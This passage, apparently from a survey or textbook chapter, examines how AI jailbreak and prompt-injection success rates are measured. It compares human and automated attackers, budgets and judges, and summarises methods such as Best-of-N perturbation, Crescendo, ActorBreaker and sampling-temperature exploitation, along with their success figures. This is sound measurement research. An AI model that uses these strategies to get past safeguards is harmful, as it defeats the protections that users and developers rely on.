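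Both sides could learn from the target's responses, but GPT-Red probably learned more from each one. Its testing tool can return everything the target did, the probabilities it assigned to each token, and feedback from models acting as judges. Competition participants worked through a web page, and nothing in the competition's description suggests that they saw token probabilities. GPT-Red had also trained against a range of OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.5, although the scenarios and goals in this test were new to it.

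Wallace and colleagues ran the same test with the ordinary GPT-5.5, which hadn't been through this attack training. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the average human attack, even though the human participants had been able to test and revise theirs. It did considerably better when it could try attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. This suggests that both access to the target and attack training contributed to GPT-Red's lead over people.

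In one of the paper's experiments, an internal OpenAI model tried to make a GPT-5-series model break an instruction from its developer. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each response than when it made independent attempts, especially when it had many queries. On the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries, and it also tended to use more queries.

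A third experiment measured tokens instead of queries. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each had three runs to try to steal data from a coding agent in ten tasks. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

No people took part in these experiments, so they don't show whether GPT-Red needs fewer queries than a skilled person. They also don't account for the resources needed to create GPT-Red. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power to train it as it used for the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of a recent GPT-5-series product. An organisation without that much computing power would have to use an ordinary model, which had a smaller advantage over people.

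Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, and that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. They report that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations. The 84% figure applies to prompt injection, where its training was strongest. OpenAI plans to keep using human testers alongside it.

The comparison may already differ for newer models. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate on the copied competition then fell below 4%. When OpenAI reran human attacks from the competition against GPT-5.6, none genuinely worked, but people had written those attacks for older models. A fair comparison on GPT-5.6 would need new human attackers who could adapt to its responses.

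### How the answer depends on what is counted

In the Crucible study, counting attempts instead of users reverses the result. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per session for automation and 8.0 for manual work, but these numbers add up to the total of 214,271 attempts only if they are averages per user per challenge. If so, users who automated needed about 680 attempts for each challenge they solved, and manual users needed about 17.

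The automated users were more likely than people to solve a challenge eventually, but each of their attempts was far less likely to succeed. Automated attempts cost very little, so a low success rate per attempt is not a major disadvantage unless the target limits the number of attempts or blocks suspicious users.

The table sets the main comparisons side by side. The figures for solves per 1,000 attempts follow from the averages above.

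| Study | What the figure counts | People | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | Challenges that a user eventually solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Mulla and colleagues | Solves per 1,000 attempts | about 60 | about 1.5 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Scenarios broken by anyone in the crowd, or by one search | 100% | 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Scenarios broken by the best individual, or by one search | 75% | 69% |
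| OpenAI | Scenarios, probably with one human attack for each | 13% | 84% |

The share of human submissions that succeed can be misleading, even within one competition. In one challenge set by Nasr and colleagues, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 43.7% succeeded with a defence that marks off the text the model should trust. The defence is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The competition gave more points for shorter attacks, so participants had a reason to keep submitting shortened versions after their first success, and they may have done this more in one case than in the other. Only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with a different defence, but that is enough for the scenario to count as broken.

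In the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the easiest, whether one counts attempts or scenarios. The gap between them was 17-fold by attempts (0.5% for Opus and 8.5% for Gemini) but less than threefold by scenarios (35% and 100%), so the order of the models is more reliable than the size of the gap.

Each kind of attacker also found failures that the other missed, however the results are counted. People broke nine scenarios that the search by Nasr and colleagues did not. The reverse happened on Crucible's "deeptweak" challenge, which requires very precise control over a model's output. Nine of about 16 users who automated their attacks solved it, but none of the roughly 17 who worked by hand did. More search runs or more manual users might have closed these gaps. Even so, they are the best evidence in these studies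 for using both kinds of attacker, regardless of which had the higher average.

Part of the disagreement between the studies may reflect progress in AI. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues concluded that human attackers were often more successful than automated ones. Their automated search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced nine months later, started from a much stronger model and was trained extensively to attack. For tasks with a fixed goal and a clear test of success, the advantage has probably moved towards automation, at least for developers who can train an attacker of this kind.

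There is much less evidence about open-ended testing. In every study here, the organisers decided in advance what counted as a failure, and the attackers only had to find a way to produce it. A red team often has to work out what could go wrong. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews published exercises and reports that people could use their judgement to turn a description of the context into a strategy, whereas automated attackers needed detailed instructions about methods. But automated attackers could work with any interface or target, while human testers mostly had simple ones. None of the three comparisons measured whether people or automated attackers are better at discovering harms that nobody had listed in advance.

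## What does an attack success rate measure?

The studies of people and programs disagreed partly because the researchers counted different things. Even one set of results can give several success rates. In this invented example, two testers, Ana and Ben, each make two attempts at each of five goals.

| Goal | Ana, 1st attempt | Ana, 2nd attempt | Ben, 1st attempt | Ben, 2nd attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
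| A | success | success | – | success |
| B | – | success | – | – |
| C | – | – | – | success |
| D | – | – | success | – |
| E | – | – | – | – |

Six of the 20 attempts succeeded, a rate of 30% per attempt. If only first attempts count, the rate is 20% (2 of 10). Ana reached two of the five goals (40%) and Ben reached three (60%). Between them they reached every goal except E, so the share of goals reached by at least one tester is 80%. If a goal counts only when both testers reach it, only goal A qualifies and the rate is 20%.

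All these figures are correct, but they measure different things. A company that wants to know how many attacks its filters will let through needs the rate per attempt. If a single forbidden answer is enough to do damage, the share of goals that at least one attacker reached matters more.

The difference can be huge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Just over 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Yet participants got every model to show every target behaviour, so the rate per behaviour was 100%.

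Many attacks also come in variants, which gives researchers another choice. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 variants of an attack that teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the average variant succeeded on 16% of 100 goals and the best one on 81%. At least one variant worked for every goal, so the combined success rate was 100%. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing the average, best and combined rates. Part of the gap between 81% and 100% may come from having 36 tries at each goal instead of one, which researchers could measure by sending the best variant 36 times for each goal.

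Inconsistent terms also make success rates harder to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one research team uses "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one attempt reached, while another uses it for the success rate of the best single attack template. The "Top-1" figure for the Mistral results could therefore be 100% or 81%, depending on the definition.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses a much stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" in all k evaluations. It argues that an attack that works reliably is more dangerous than one that succeeds once by chance. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points but did not change the attacks' ranking. The drop disappeared when the researchers switched off the judge's randomness, so in this experiment the stricter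 rule mostly removed inconsistent verdicts rather than unreliable attacks.

### The probability behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial as an analogy to explain when two success rates are comparable. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these percentages because they are estimates of how likely future patients are to survive. If the trial had measured two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one, the percentages would not be comparable, however many patients took part.

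An attack success rate is also an estimate of an underlying probability. The researchers define this probability with three components, which together make up what they call a probabilistic threat model:

- the success criterion, s, which specifies the responses that really count as undesirable
- the goal distribution, D, which describes what attackers want and how often they want it
- the conditions, C, which cover what the attacker knows, controls and can spend

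In the simplest case, with one response R to each goal P, the probability is

α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1], with P drawn from D and R produced under C.

With several responses per goal, the probability also depends on the rule for combining them, such as "at least one success". An actual test uses a finite list of goals in place of D and a judge in place of s. The observed rate estimates α well only if both are good substitutes.

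Two success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, which the researchers call *conceptual coherence*, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each observed rate accurately measures its own probability. A larger sample reduces random error but can't fix a failure of either condition. A precise definition isn't enough either. The researchers give the example of counting a response as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus", a criterion that anyone could measure perfectly but that has nothing to do with safety.

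Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the test questions, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Results from different procedures can also be comparable. To measure toxic speech in Canada, a researcher needs separate tests in English and French, but both can use one definition of toxicity.

Nasr and colleagues faced this kind of mismatch in their competition between people and programs. The competition platform counted a human attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's task and finished the user's original task, while an automated attack had to achieve only the attacker's task. For their main results, the researchers therefore recounted the human attacks by the easier criterion. The success criteria then matched, but the two rates still measured different probabilities,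 because one was for a whole crowd of people and the other was for a single automated search.

### An 89% success rate against 31%

The main example that Chouldechova and colleagues analyse comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words, such as the temperature. Huang and colleagues compared this attack with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to attach to a request. They reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that their method was more effective.

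The two methods had very different numbers of chances to succeed. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers tried 49 combinations of settings and collected eight responses with each, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. For GCG, a program refined the string over 500 steps, and the researchers collected a single response using the final string. The 89% therefore roughly estimates the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% estimates the chance that a single response does.

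This difference is large enough to account for the whole gap. Even if each response independently has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, for example by trying 392 of the 500 strings the program produced along the way.

To measure the effect of the settings themselves, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 responses to each request at every combination of settings. On the 13B model, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at almost every combination, except at the highest temperatures. That is lower than GCG's 31%, though the figures come from separate experiments. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

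The success rate over many responses can rise while the rate for a single response stays flat. Suppose there are only two requests. At a low temperature, one succeeds 40% of the time and the other never does. At a high temperature, both succeed 20% of the time. The average for a single response is 20% in both cases. But with 49 responses to each request, the attacker will almost certainly succeed at least once on both requests at the high temperature, and on only one of them at the low temperature. In the real results, too, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try as the temperature rose, but fewer had no chance at all.

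Llama 2 is from 2023, so the success rates of attacks against it are weak evidence about current models. But the same counting problem arises with any model whose answers vary from one try to the next.

### Sending the plain request again

If many tries can make a weak attack look strong, researchers should check whether an elaborate jailbreak works better than repeating the plain request many times. Not all published comparisons have done this. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models and allowed about 50 tries for each goal, but its baseline was a single response to the plain request. That baseline succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat.

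Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to the same model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% (±4 points), and most of the others were below 60%. So resending a request appeared to work about as well as the best jailbreak and better than most of the others.

This result has two weaknesses. The judge was different from the one used for the 17 jailbreaks, and a temperature of 2.0 is so high that the model may produce nonsense, which a judge can misclassify as a harmful answer.

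A later experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, helps to show how much these weaknesses matter. They sent 50 plain requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. When they had collected only one response per request, none had succeeded. With 100 responses, the share of requests with at least one success depended heavily on the judge:

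| How success was judged | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Classifier from Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring how specific and convincing the answer was | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

Chouldechova and colleagues also used the classifier from Huang and colleagues, so their 83% probably overestimates the rate of real failures. Still, repetition alone raised the rate from zero to roughly 42% at an ordinary temperature. An increase that large is good evidence that jailbreak studies need this baseline. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the plain request once with a single response and once with the same settings and number of responses as the attack. The difference between the attack and the second baseline shows how much the altered wording contributes.

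They also found that the number of tries can change which attack succeeds more often. On Vicuna-7B, another old model, an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32% of goals with one response each. An attack that keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses each. When both could use at most five responses, the story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

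Repeated tries count as separate chances only if something differs between them. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that the researchers had sent an identical attack 100 times for each goal to a model with a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed, so the 100 tries were in effect one try repeated. The problem was easy to miss because each response looked normal when read alone. The researchers raised the temperature to 1.0 and ran everything again. To detect this problem, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses for each goal by the number of tries.

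### Do the goals describe real harms?

Even with matched attempts and a perfect judge, a success rate is misleading if the requests aren't harmful. *JailbreakRadar* uses ten requests for each of 16 categories, which Chu and colleagues drew from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. In some categories, including adult content, 80% to 94% of the requests succeeded on certain models without any jailbreak.

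Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to find out why. One request in the adult-content category was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was about how paid subscriptions work on adult websites. A model that answers these requests hasn't violated the policies under any reasonable reading.

They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. A helpful answer would clearly violate the policy for only one request, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two. The wording was much of the problem. Most of the requests began with "Can you" or "Could you", so a model could say yes without doing anything forbidden. When asked whether it could write policy proposals for a candidate, Llama 3 asked for more details. Another request, for "campaign materials", did not mention politics,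 and the model treated it as a request about marketing.

*JailbreakRadar* reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. Their own classification also involves judgement, because OpenAI's policy banned "facilitating" political campaigning and people can reasonably disagree about whether general advice counts. But even if all seven borderline requests violate the policy, a fifth of the requests on the list do not.

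Similar problems affect other lists. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checked five published sets and removed or rewrote between 32% and 56% of the requests in four of them. The fifth needed no changes. Some of the removed or rewritten requests were harmless, such as a question about treating high blood pressure. Others were too mild to trigger a refusal reliably, or had a good answer that was harmless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier removed duplicates from published lists, along with requests that were vague or impossible to answer.

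Both projects also removed or rewrote requests that models did not refuse. That makes sense for comparing jailbreaks, because an attack can't improve on a request that already works. But it makes the list worse for judging a model's overall safety, because it leaves out harmful requests that the model answers without a jailbreak, which are serious failures.

Duplicate requests also distort a rate. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 45% of the requests in AdvBench were nearly identical to at least one other request in the set, and more than 11% were almost exact copies. A model that fails on one version will probably fail on the others, so a popular theme counts many times. For the same reason, the 520 requests provide less information than 520 independent ones would. The interval of 3.4% to 7.2% for the GCG attack on Llama-3 assumed independence, so the true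 uncertainty is greater.

Two lists of requests for the same harm category may not test the same thing, either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks whose harm categories all came from the usage policies of major AI providers. They ranked 13 open models by how often each gave unsafe answers and compared the rankings from different benchmarks. The average rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.84 for fraud, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. The benchmarks also use different judges, which explains part of the disagreement. But when they kept the judge the same and changed only the requests, a typical model's unsafe rate still varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

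Comparisons between the safest and least safe models stayed fairly consistent. Gemma-2-9B ranked among the three safest under every combination of requests and judge that distinguished between models, but the rank of one model adapted for finance ranged across nine of the 13 positions. A small difference between two mid-ranked models on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

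Comparing different harms on the same model is harder still. Chouldechova and colleagues object to claims such as that a model is more vulnerable to requests about adult content than to requests for hate speech, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the two sets of requests. One set may be like a beginners' exam and the other like a graduate one. The comparison would make sense if both sets reflected the harmful requests that users actually send, because the rates would then describe how the system behaves in real use.

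### Making comparisons that hold up

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for tests whose results people will compare. Researchers should define what they are measuring, including who the attacker is and what counts as success. They should make sure the underlying probabilities are comparable and would support their intended conclusion. They should check that complying with each request on the list would really be a failure. And they should report the judge's accuracy separately for each target system and attack method, since a judge that makes more mistakes on one model can create an apparent difference where none exists.

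They also found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers can rarely correct a bad comparison afterwards unless the researchers kept detailed records. A reader with the full table of Ana's and Ben's attempts can calculate every rate in the example, but one who knows only the 60% success rate can't calculate the others.

The goal distribution is the hardest part of this advice to follow. A company can sample the harmful requests its own users send, but outside researchers usually can't see those requests, so they have to invent a mixture of goals. The resulting rate applies to that mixture. This is less of a problem for a developer who compares two versions of a model on the same goals, provided neither version was trained on them.

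An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), argued that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later version, which sets conditions for a valid comparison, is more useful, because a general rule against comparison would also exclude carefully matched tests. Nguyen and colleagues have since used the conditions to separate counting problems from judging problems, and Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* teaches them.

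Kaur accepts the criticism but rejects the conclusion some people have drawn from such work, that safety benchmarks are almost worthless. Kaur also points out that even a valid success rate may be poor evidence about safety. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. It is then only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one (15% against 10%). A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but just 10% of safe ones is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model (90% against 10%). Both campaigns have the same success rate against unsafe models, so that rate can't be used to tell which is the better test.

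Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces measurements. A team that only wants examples of failures doesn't need comparable rates.

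## How does the attack budget change the result?

An attacker who can keep trying will usually achieve more goals than one with a single attempt. The 89% success rate for Generation Exploitation came from 392 responses per goal, and a smaller budget would have given a lower figure. The size of the drop depends on how the chance of success varies between goals and on whether the attacker learns from failed attempts.

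### From one attempt to many

Suppose that an attempt at a particular goal succeeds with probability p, and that each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of reaching the goal at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01, this chance is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. For a test with n goals, where goal i has single-attempt probability pᵢ, the expected ASR@K is the average over the goals:

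ASR@K = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ].

The order of these steps matters because two systems with the same average at K = 1 can have very different averages at larger K. Suppose every goal on System A has p = 0.01, while on System B 1% of the goals succeed every time and the other 99% never do. Both systems have an ASR@1 of 1%, but at K = 100 System A's rate is about 63% and System B's is still 1%. System B's developer has a few specific weaknesses to fix, whereas almost any goal will succeed on System A given enough attempts.

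Rankings can also reverse. On System C, 5% of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, so with one attempt per goal it looks five times as vulnerable as System A. From the sixth attempt on, System A has the higher success rate.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a reversal of this kind between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that made small random changes to the text of each request did worse than the other, ADV-LLM, with a single attempt, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

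For a given ASR@1, the rate at a larger K is highest when all goals are equally easy, as on System A. Putting the average rate into the formula for a single goal therefore gives an upper limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes a test of indirect prompt injection in which Astra withstood 99.79% of the attacker's queries. If the remaining 0.21% were spread evenly over the scenarios, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would succeed in about 88% of them. If nearly all the successes came from a few scenarios, the figure would be far lower. We can't tell from the average rate alone which case is closer to the truth.

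For jailbreaks over several turns, OpenAI reports results as a function of the attack budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the pass rate is 1 − ASR@n. A curve like this is much more informative than a single rate. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that results are likely to vary more at high budgets, because the automated judge also has to be right about every attempt.

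### Why success often grows slowly

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues introduced Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a program makes random changes to a forbidden request and keeps sending new versions until one works. They noticed a regular pattern in the success rates of several commercial models:

−log(ASR@K) ≈ aK⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the type of input. Once ASR@K is close to 1, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of goals that the attacker hasn't reached, so that share falls as a power of K. If b is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve it. On System A, by contrast, every 69 further attempts halve the share, however many came before.

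The formula for a single goal instead predicts a fast, exponential decline. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data from Hughes and colleagues, which covered 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They found that the decline was exponential for each individual request and followed a power law only when averaged over requests.

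The power law comes from the hardest goals. After K attempts, the attacker has probably reached the goals whose p is well above 1/K and probably missed those whose p is well below it, so the share of goals still unreached is roughly the share with p below 1/K. If the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, that share is proportional to K⁻ᵇ, which is the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this condition on the density is sufficient and, under mild assumptions, necessary.

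Llama 3 8B didn't fit the pattern. The share of unreached goals fell faster than any power law because the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so no very hard requests were left to slow the decline in the average.

### Predicting a large budget from a small test

Sending 1,000 attempts at every goal is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a way to forecast the result from fewer attempts. They assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When α is small, many goals have a success probability close to zero.

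The tester first makes n attempts at each goal and counts the successes. A standard statistical fit to these counts gives α and β. It works with the raw counts instead of treating 3 successes in 100 as a p of exactly 0.03, which would ignore sampling noise. For large K, the model then implies

ASR@K ≈ 1 − cK⁻ᵅ,

where c depends on α and β. This is again a power law, with α as the exponent. The version that worked best in most of their tests starts from the measured rate at n attempts and uses only α:

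ASR@K ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/K)ᵅ.

Suppose the attacker has reached 60% of goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1⁰·⁴, or about 84%. With an α of 0.2, the same measured rate would give a forecast of only about 75%.

The beta model also describes systems that fall between System A and System B. For example, a system with an ASR@1 of 1% and an α of 0.4 has an attack success rate of about 40% at 100 attempts and 73% at 1,000.

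Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000). Their mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline. Either error is low for a tenfold extrapolation and small enough for most practical purposes.

Extrapolating much further is riskier. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law. In Biroli's model, the difficulty of a goal, measured as −log p, follows a bell curve. This gives fewer extremely hard goals than a beta distribution does, so the exponent rises as the budget grows. If so, a forecast with a fixed exponent would underestimate how often a very persistent attacker succeeds.

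Biroli's fitted values for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, imply an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and about 1.5 at 10,000. A fixed exponent of 0.5 would predict that about 4% of goals remain unreached after 10,000 attempts, while Biroli's formula predicts less than 1%. At 1,000 attempts the two forecasts differ by only about five percentage points, which may be why the simpler fixed-exponent model did so well in the tests by Feng and colleagues.

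Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 variants of each request and checked its predictions against a separate run with 10,000. The predictions held under two automated judges and on requests left out of the fitting. This is good evidence, but it comes from five open models with at most 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments also used an attack that adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outsider can't do to a commercial system, although Biroli found the same structure with random changes to characters. Whether the exponent drifts the same way on the largest current models is still unknown.

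Others had reported that the power law eventually gives way to a faster, exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to the finite list of goals in any real test, one of which must be the hardest. Once the budget is large enough to give attacks a real chance of achieving even that goal, the average declines exponentially. The apparent change would then result from the list, and a longer list with harder goals would postpone it.

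Biroli also separates the number of variants of a request from the number of responses to each variant, which many studies combine into one budget. Suppose half of all variants succeed 20% of the time and the other half never work. Trying ten different variants with one response each gives a 65% chance of at least one success. Trying one variant with ten responses gives only a 45% chance, because half the time the attacker has picked a variant that can't work. Both tests involve ten attempts, so a report should give the number of variants and the number of responses per variant separately.

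### When a forecast fails

Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values apply only to one set of goals and one combination of attacker, target system and judge. A forecast made with AdvBench requests is not reliable for another set of requests, and a developer who adds a filter has to measure the values again.

Very hard goals are a problem for any forecast. If 100 attempts at a goal have all failed, its chance of success per attempt, p, may be 0.005, one in a million, or zero. These cases look the same in the data, yet the success rate at 100,000 attempts depends mostly on how common each of them is. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by counting how many goals fall into this unmeasurable range and fitting a curve that puts the same share there. On artificial data with a known answer, this was far more efficient than extending the success curve directly. The shape of the curve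 within that range is still an assumption.

The most serious failure occurs when attackers learn between attempts. The chance of success then changes during the campaign, and the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K),

where each p is the chance that the attempt succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Imagine an attacker whose chance starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 points with each attempt. After 10 attempts, the total chance of success is about 5%. A tester who assumed independent attempts would put the chance per attempt at 0.55% and forecast 42% success after 100. The true figure is over 99%.

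An attacker that learns from earlier attempts can also get stuck on one idea, as the question generator trained by Perez and colleagues did with invisibility. If that idea doesn't work on a goal, the next hundred attempts may barely raise the chance of success. On a live service, the defender may also ban the account or fix the weakness, and the chance of success can then fall to zero in the middle of a campaign.

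Biroli excludes attacks such as GCG and PAIR, which revise each attempt based on earlier ones. The formula for independent attempts can still be useful for these attacks if the tester treats a whole campaign as one trial. If a campaign of 50 queries reaches a goal with probability p, then at least one of K separate campaigns, each starting from scratch, reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Estimating p requires running several campaigns per goal, which few studies do.

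### A learning attacker over 100 attempts

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) measured how a learning attacker's success grows with its budget. Its program writes an invented conversation ending in the harmful request, and sends the whole conversation to the target model in a single query. A judge scores the response from 0 to 5 for harm. The program stores the attempt with its score and the judge's reasons, and an attacking model uses a selection of these records to write the next attempt. The target was set to respond deterministically, so later successes came from different attacks, not from repeating the same attack until it worked.

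The program had up to 100 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench goals. The table shows the share of goals it reached within 10, 50 and 100 attempts. A score of 4 means a nearly complete set of harmful instructions, and a score of 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

| Target model | Score of 4 or more: 10 | 50 | 100 | Score of 5: 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 40% | 74% | 90% | 28% | 46% | 72% |
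| gpt-oss 20B | 76% | 96% | 100% | 48% | 78% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 68% | 90% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 88% | 94% |

(Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues call these two measures "ASR@4" and "ASR@5". The numbers refer to harm scores, so their ASR@4 is not the success rate after four attempts.)

With the lower threshold, the gap between the most and least resistant models shrinks from 60 percentage points after 10 attempts to 10 points after 100. Three of the models have reached 100% by then, so the test can no longer distinguish them. A larger budget gives a more realistic picture of a determined attacker, but it is not always better for comparing models.

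The researchers conclude that most of the gains come early and that large budgets are often inefficient. That is true of the weaker models but not of the strongest one, gpt-oss 120B. Its share of goals with a score of 5 rose by 18 points between 10 and 50 attempts, to 46%, and by another 26 points between 50 and 100, to 72%, with no sign of a plateau. A tester who stopped at 50 attempts would have had no reason to expect such a large further increase.

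The budget also affects the comparison with other attacks. Crescendo, an attack that leads a harmless conversation step by step towards a forbidden request, reached 56% of the goals on gpt-oss 120B at the lower threshold. ContextualJailbreak reached 40% after 10 attempts, behind Crescendo, and 74% after 50, well ahead of it. Its final lead of 34 points is partly due to its long search.

### Five attacks under a common limit

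If attacks come with different budgets, the obvious remedy is to give them all the same one. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, did this for five multi-turn jailbreaks, using 159 HarmBench goals. They first ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, which allowed up to 50 interactions with the target model. They then ran all five with at most 10 interactions, at most three retries of any one turn, and no restarts after a failed conversation. The success rates are shares of goals:

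| Attack | GPT-4o, original settings | GPT-4o, common limit | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-5, common limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |

The success rates of Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door, which moves from small requests to larger ones, fell little or not at all. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half on both models. The pattern was the same on two Llama models, where ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 27 points on the smaller model and 36 on the larger.

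The attacks that lost most are the ones that depend on starting again. ActorBreaker can switch to a different character when a conversation fails, XTeaming can restart with another strategy, and Chain of Attack can go back several steps and try a new route. Crescendo mostly follows a single path. On GPT-4o it trailed XTeaming by almost 14 points under the original settings and led it by almost 8 under the common limit. (Its own rise of 5 points amounts to eight goals, which could easily be chance.)

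The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from fewer interactions and how much from the ban on restarts. A common limit also favours some attacks over others, because an attack designed to explore many routes will do badly if it can explore only one. The results show which attack is best for someone with 10 interactions and no restarts. The other columns are more relevant to someone who can restart freely.

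These figures also depend on each attack's own judge, and some judges were more lenient than others. When Zhang and colleagues applied the common limit and required three judges to agree, Crescendo had the highest rate on three of the four models and XTeaming had the highest on the fourth, GPT-5. Chain of Attack, which had led on GPT-5 with 81.1%, fell to 11.3%.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues repeated whole attacks several times, combining each method's way of writing prompts with XTeaming's rules for retrying. Crescendo's prompts reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The success rate of XTeaming's prompts, which used a new strategy in each run, rose more gradually to about the same level. Crescendo would therefore have looked better if the comparison had stopped after two runs.

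### Attempts, hours and dollars

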